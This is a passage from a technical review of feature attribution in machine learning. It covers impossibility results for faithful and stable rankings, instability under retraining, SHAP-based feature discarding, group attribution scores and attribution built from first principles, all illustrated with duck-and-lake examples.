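The researchers prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models put two correlated features in opposite orders. The proof takes four lines, and they also checked it in the proof assistant Lean. For example, suppose that 98 percent of duck photographs include water and that photographs of other classes rarely do. One network recognises the duck and another recognises the water, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs differs by only a point or two. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, so say it puts the duck first. If the ranking is stable, it puts the duck first for both networks. But to be faithful to the second network, it must put the water first, which is a contradiction.

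This argument holds however the scores are computed. Even a perfect attribution method would have to give the two networks different rankings, because they rely on different things. As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem therefore does not prevent anyone from explaining one particular network. It is a problem for a researcher who examines one network and concludes that classifiers in general rely on the duck, or for an auditor whose findings must still hold after the company retrains its model.

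Correlation alone isn't enough to cause the contradiction. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and ranked higher in every retrained model. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 changed order about half the time. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68 percent of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than a tenth of the models.

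It is unclear how often one image classifier relies more on the object while another relies more on the background. Xiao and colleagues' two ResNet-50s had very different BG-gaps despite their similar accuracy. But they were also trained on different data, and both may still have relied more on the object.

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness by averaging the scores over about 25 retrained models and reporting ties. In a test on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the rate at which pairs changed order from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. But the average describes the training procedure rather than any one network. If half the networks rely on the duck and half on the lake, the average is a tie, and someone who has deployed a network that relies on the lake won't learn from the average that it fails in farmyards.

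(Caraker and colleagues also describe the 2022 theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. In the one-feature example, running the model at $t=1.5$ and $t=2.5$ is enough to tell the three functions apart.

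Testing a model on altered images takes many runs when the question is broad. Finding out whether changing ten pixels by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 percent, and the experimenter must also assume a limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A narrow question, such as whether the prediction changes when a particular meadow replaces the lake, takes one run per picture. DeGrave and colleagues asked narrow questions when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. The answer to such a question is certain, but it applies only to the replacement that the experimenter tried.

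*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines the common practice of dropping features whose average absolute SHAP value is close to zero. It proves that a feature can score exactly zero on all the real data even though the model depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect.

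Suppose that half of the photographs show both a duck and a lake and half show neither:

| Picture | Logit | SHAP value of the lake, original data | SHAP value of the lake, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Duck only | 2 | does not occur | 0.25 |
| Lake only | 1 | does not occur | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The lake has an attribution score of zero in every real photograph, yet removing it while keeping the duck would double the logit. To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each feature separately across the dataset, so that all four combinations of duck and lake occur, and compute SHAP values on the shuffled data. They prove that if a feature's average SHAP value on this data is small, the model can do without that feature. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation of SHAP values, regardless of its accuracy.

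The natural equivalent for pictures is to shuffle whole objects and backgrounds across photographs, because shuffling individual pixels would produce static. Xiao and colleagues made Mixed-Rand in roughly this way.

### Scores for groups of features

Much of the trouble with attribution scores comes from giving each feature a single number when features act together. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) proves that such scores must make errors on certain functions that multiply features together, and its calculations suggest that the smallest possible error grows exponentially with the number of features.

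Suppose a network outputs 1 when an image contains both a duck and a lake, and 0 otherwise. With only the duck present, the output is 0, so the duck's score should be 0. The same is true of the lake. With both present, the output is 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. No two numbers satisfy all three requirements.

You et al. also prove that scores for groups can remove the error entirely if there is one group for each term of the function. For the network that requires both the duck and the lake, the pair gets 1 and no other group is needed. For the network that accepts either one, the duck gets 1, the lake gets 1 and the pair gets −1. Group scores therefore differ between the two networks, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values give both networks the same scores. The right groups are hard to find because there are so many possible ones. You et al. build a classifier that learns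 up to 20 groups for each picture and adds up their contributions, so its explanations describe the new classifier and not the original network.

### Attribution from first principles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suspect that the usual list of desirable properties is itself the problem. They keep linearity, in a stronger form that covers any sum of models, and drop completeness. They then build the scores up from the simplest models they can find:

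1. Start with a function that is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. Decide what score each feature should get for this function.
2. Approximate the real model by a sum of many such functions, each multiplied by the model's value in its rectangle.
3. Add up the scores in the same way, and let the rectangles shrink.

With two features between 0 and 1, their simplest choice in step 1 leads to

$$\phi_1=\int_0^1 f(x_1,y)\,dy,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1 f(x,x_2)\,dx$$

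The duck's score is the model's average output when the duck stays as it is and the lake takes every possible value. Each feature scores ½ for the network that requires both, $f=x_1x_2$, and 1 for the network that requires at least one, $f=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. So dropping completeness makes it possible to distinguish these two networks by their scores.

The new scores fail to distinguish some other models. A network that ignores the picture and always outputs 1 also gets a score of 1 for both the duck and the lake. We could correct this by subtracting the average output without the feature being scored. The constant network's scores then fall to 0, as they should, but the other two networks both get ½ for each feature again.

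More generally, Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any linear method whose scores change little when the model changes little is a weighted average of the model's outputs, possibly with negative weights. Choosing such a method therefore means choosing the weights. In the one-feature example, a weight of +1 at $t=2.5$ and −1 at $t=1.5$ gives scores of 1, −1 and 0 for the rising, falling and flat functions, which is the direct query written as an attribution. This fits the view in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) that explanations are summary statistics of a function, whether or not they have a useful interpretation.

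The framework doesn't determine which weights to use. As a first step, Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive weights that recover the important features of a linear model, but only when those features are already known. For ReLU networks, they also derive an exact formula that sums over all the regions where the network is linear. They use random sampling for models with many features. For photographs, their simplest choice of weights would average over pictures in which every pixel except the one being scored is random, so the scores would mostly describe how the network responds to random noise.
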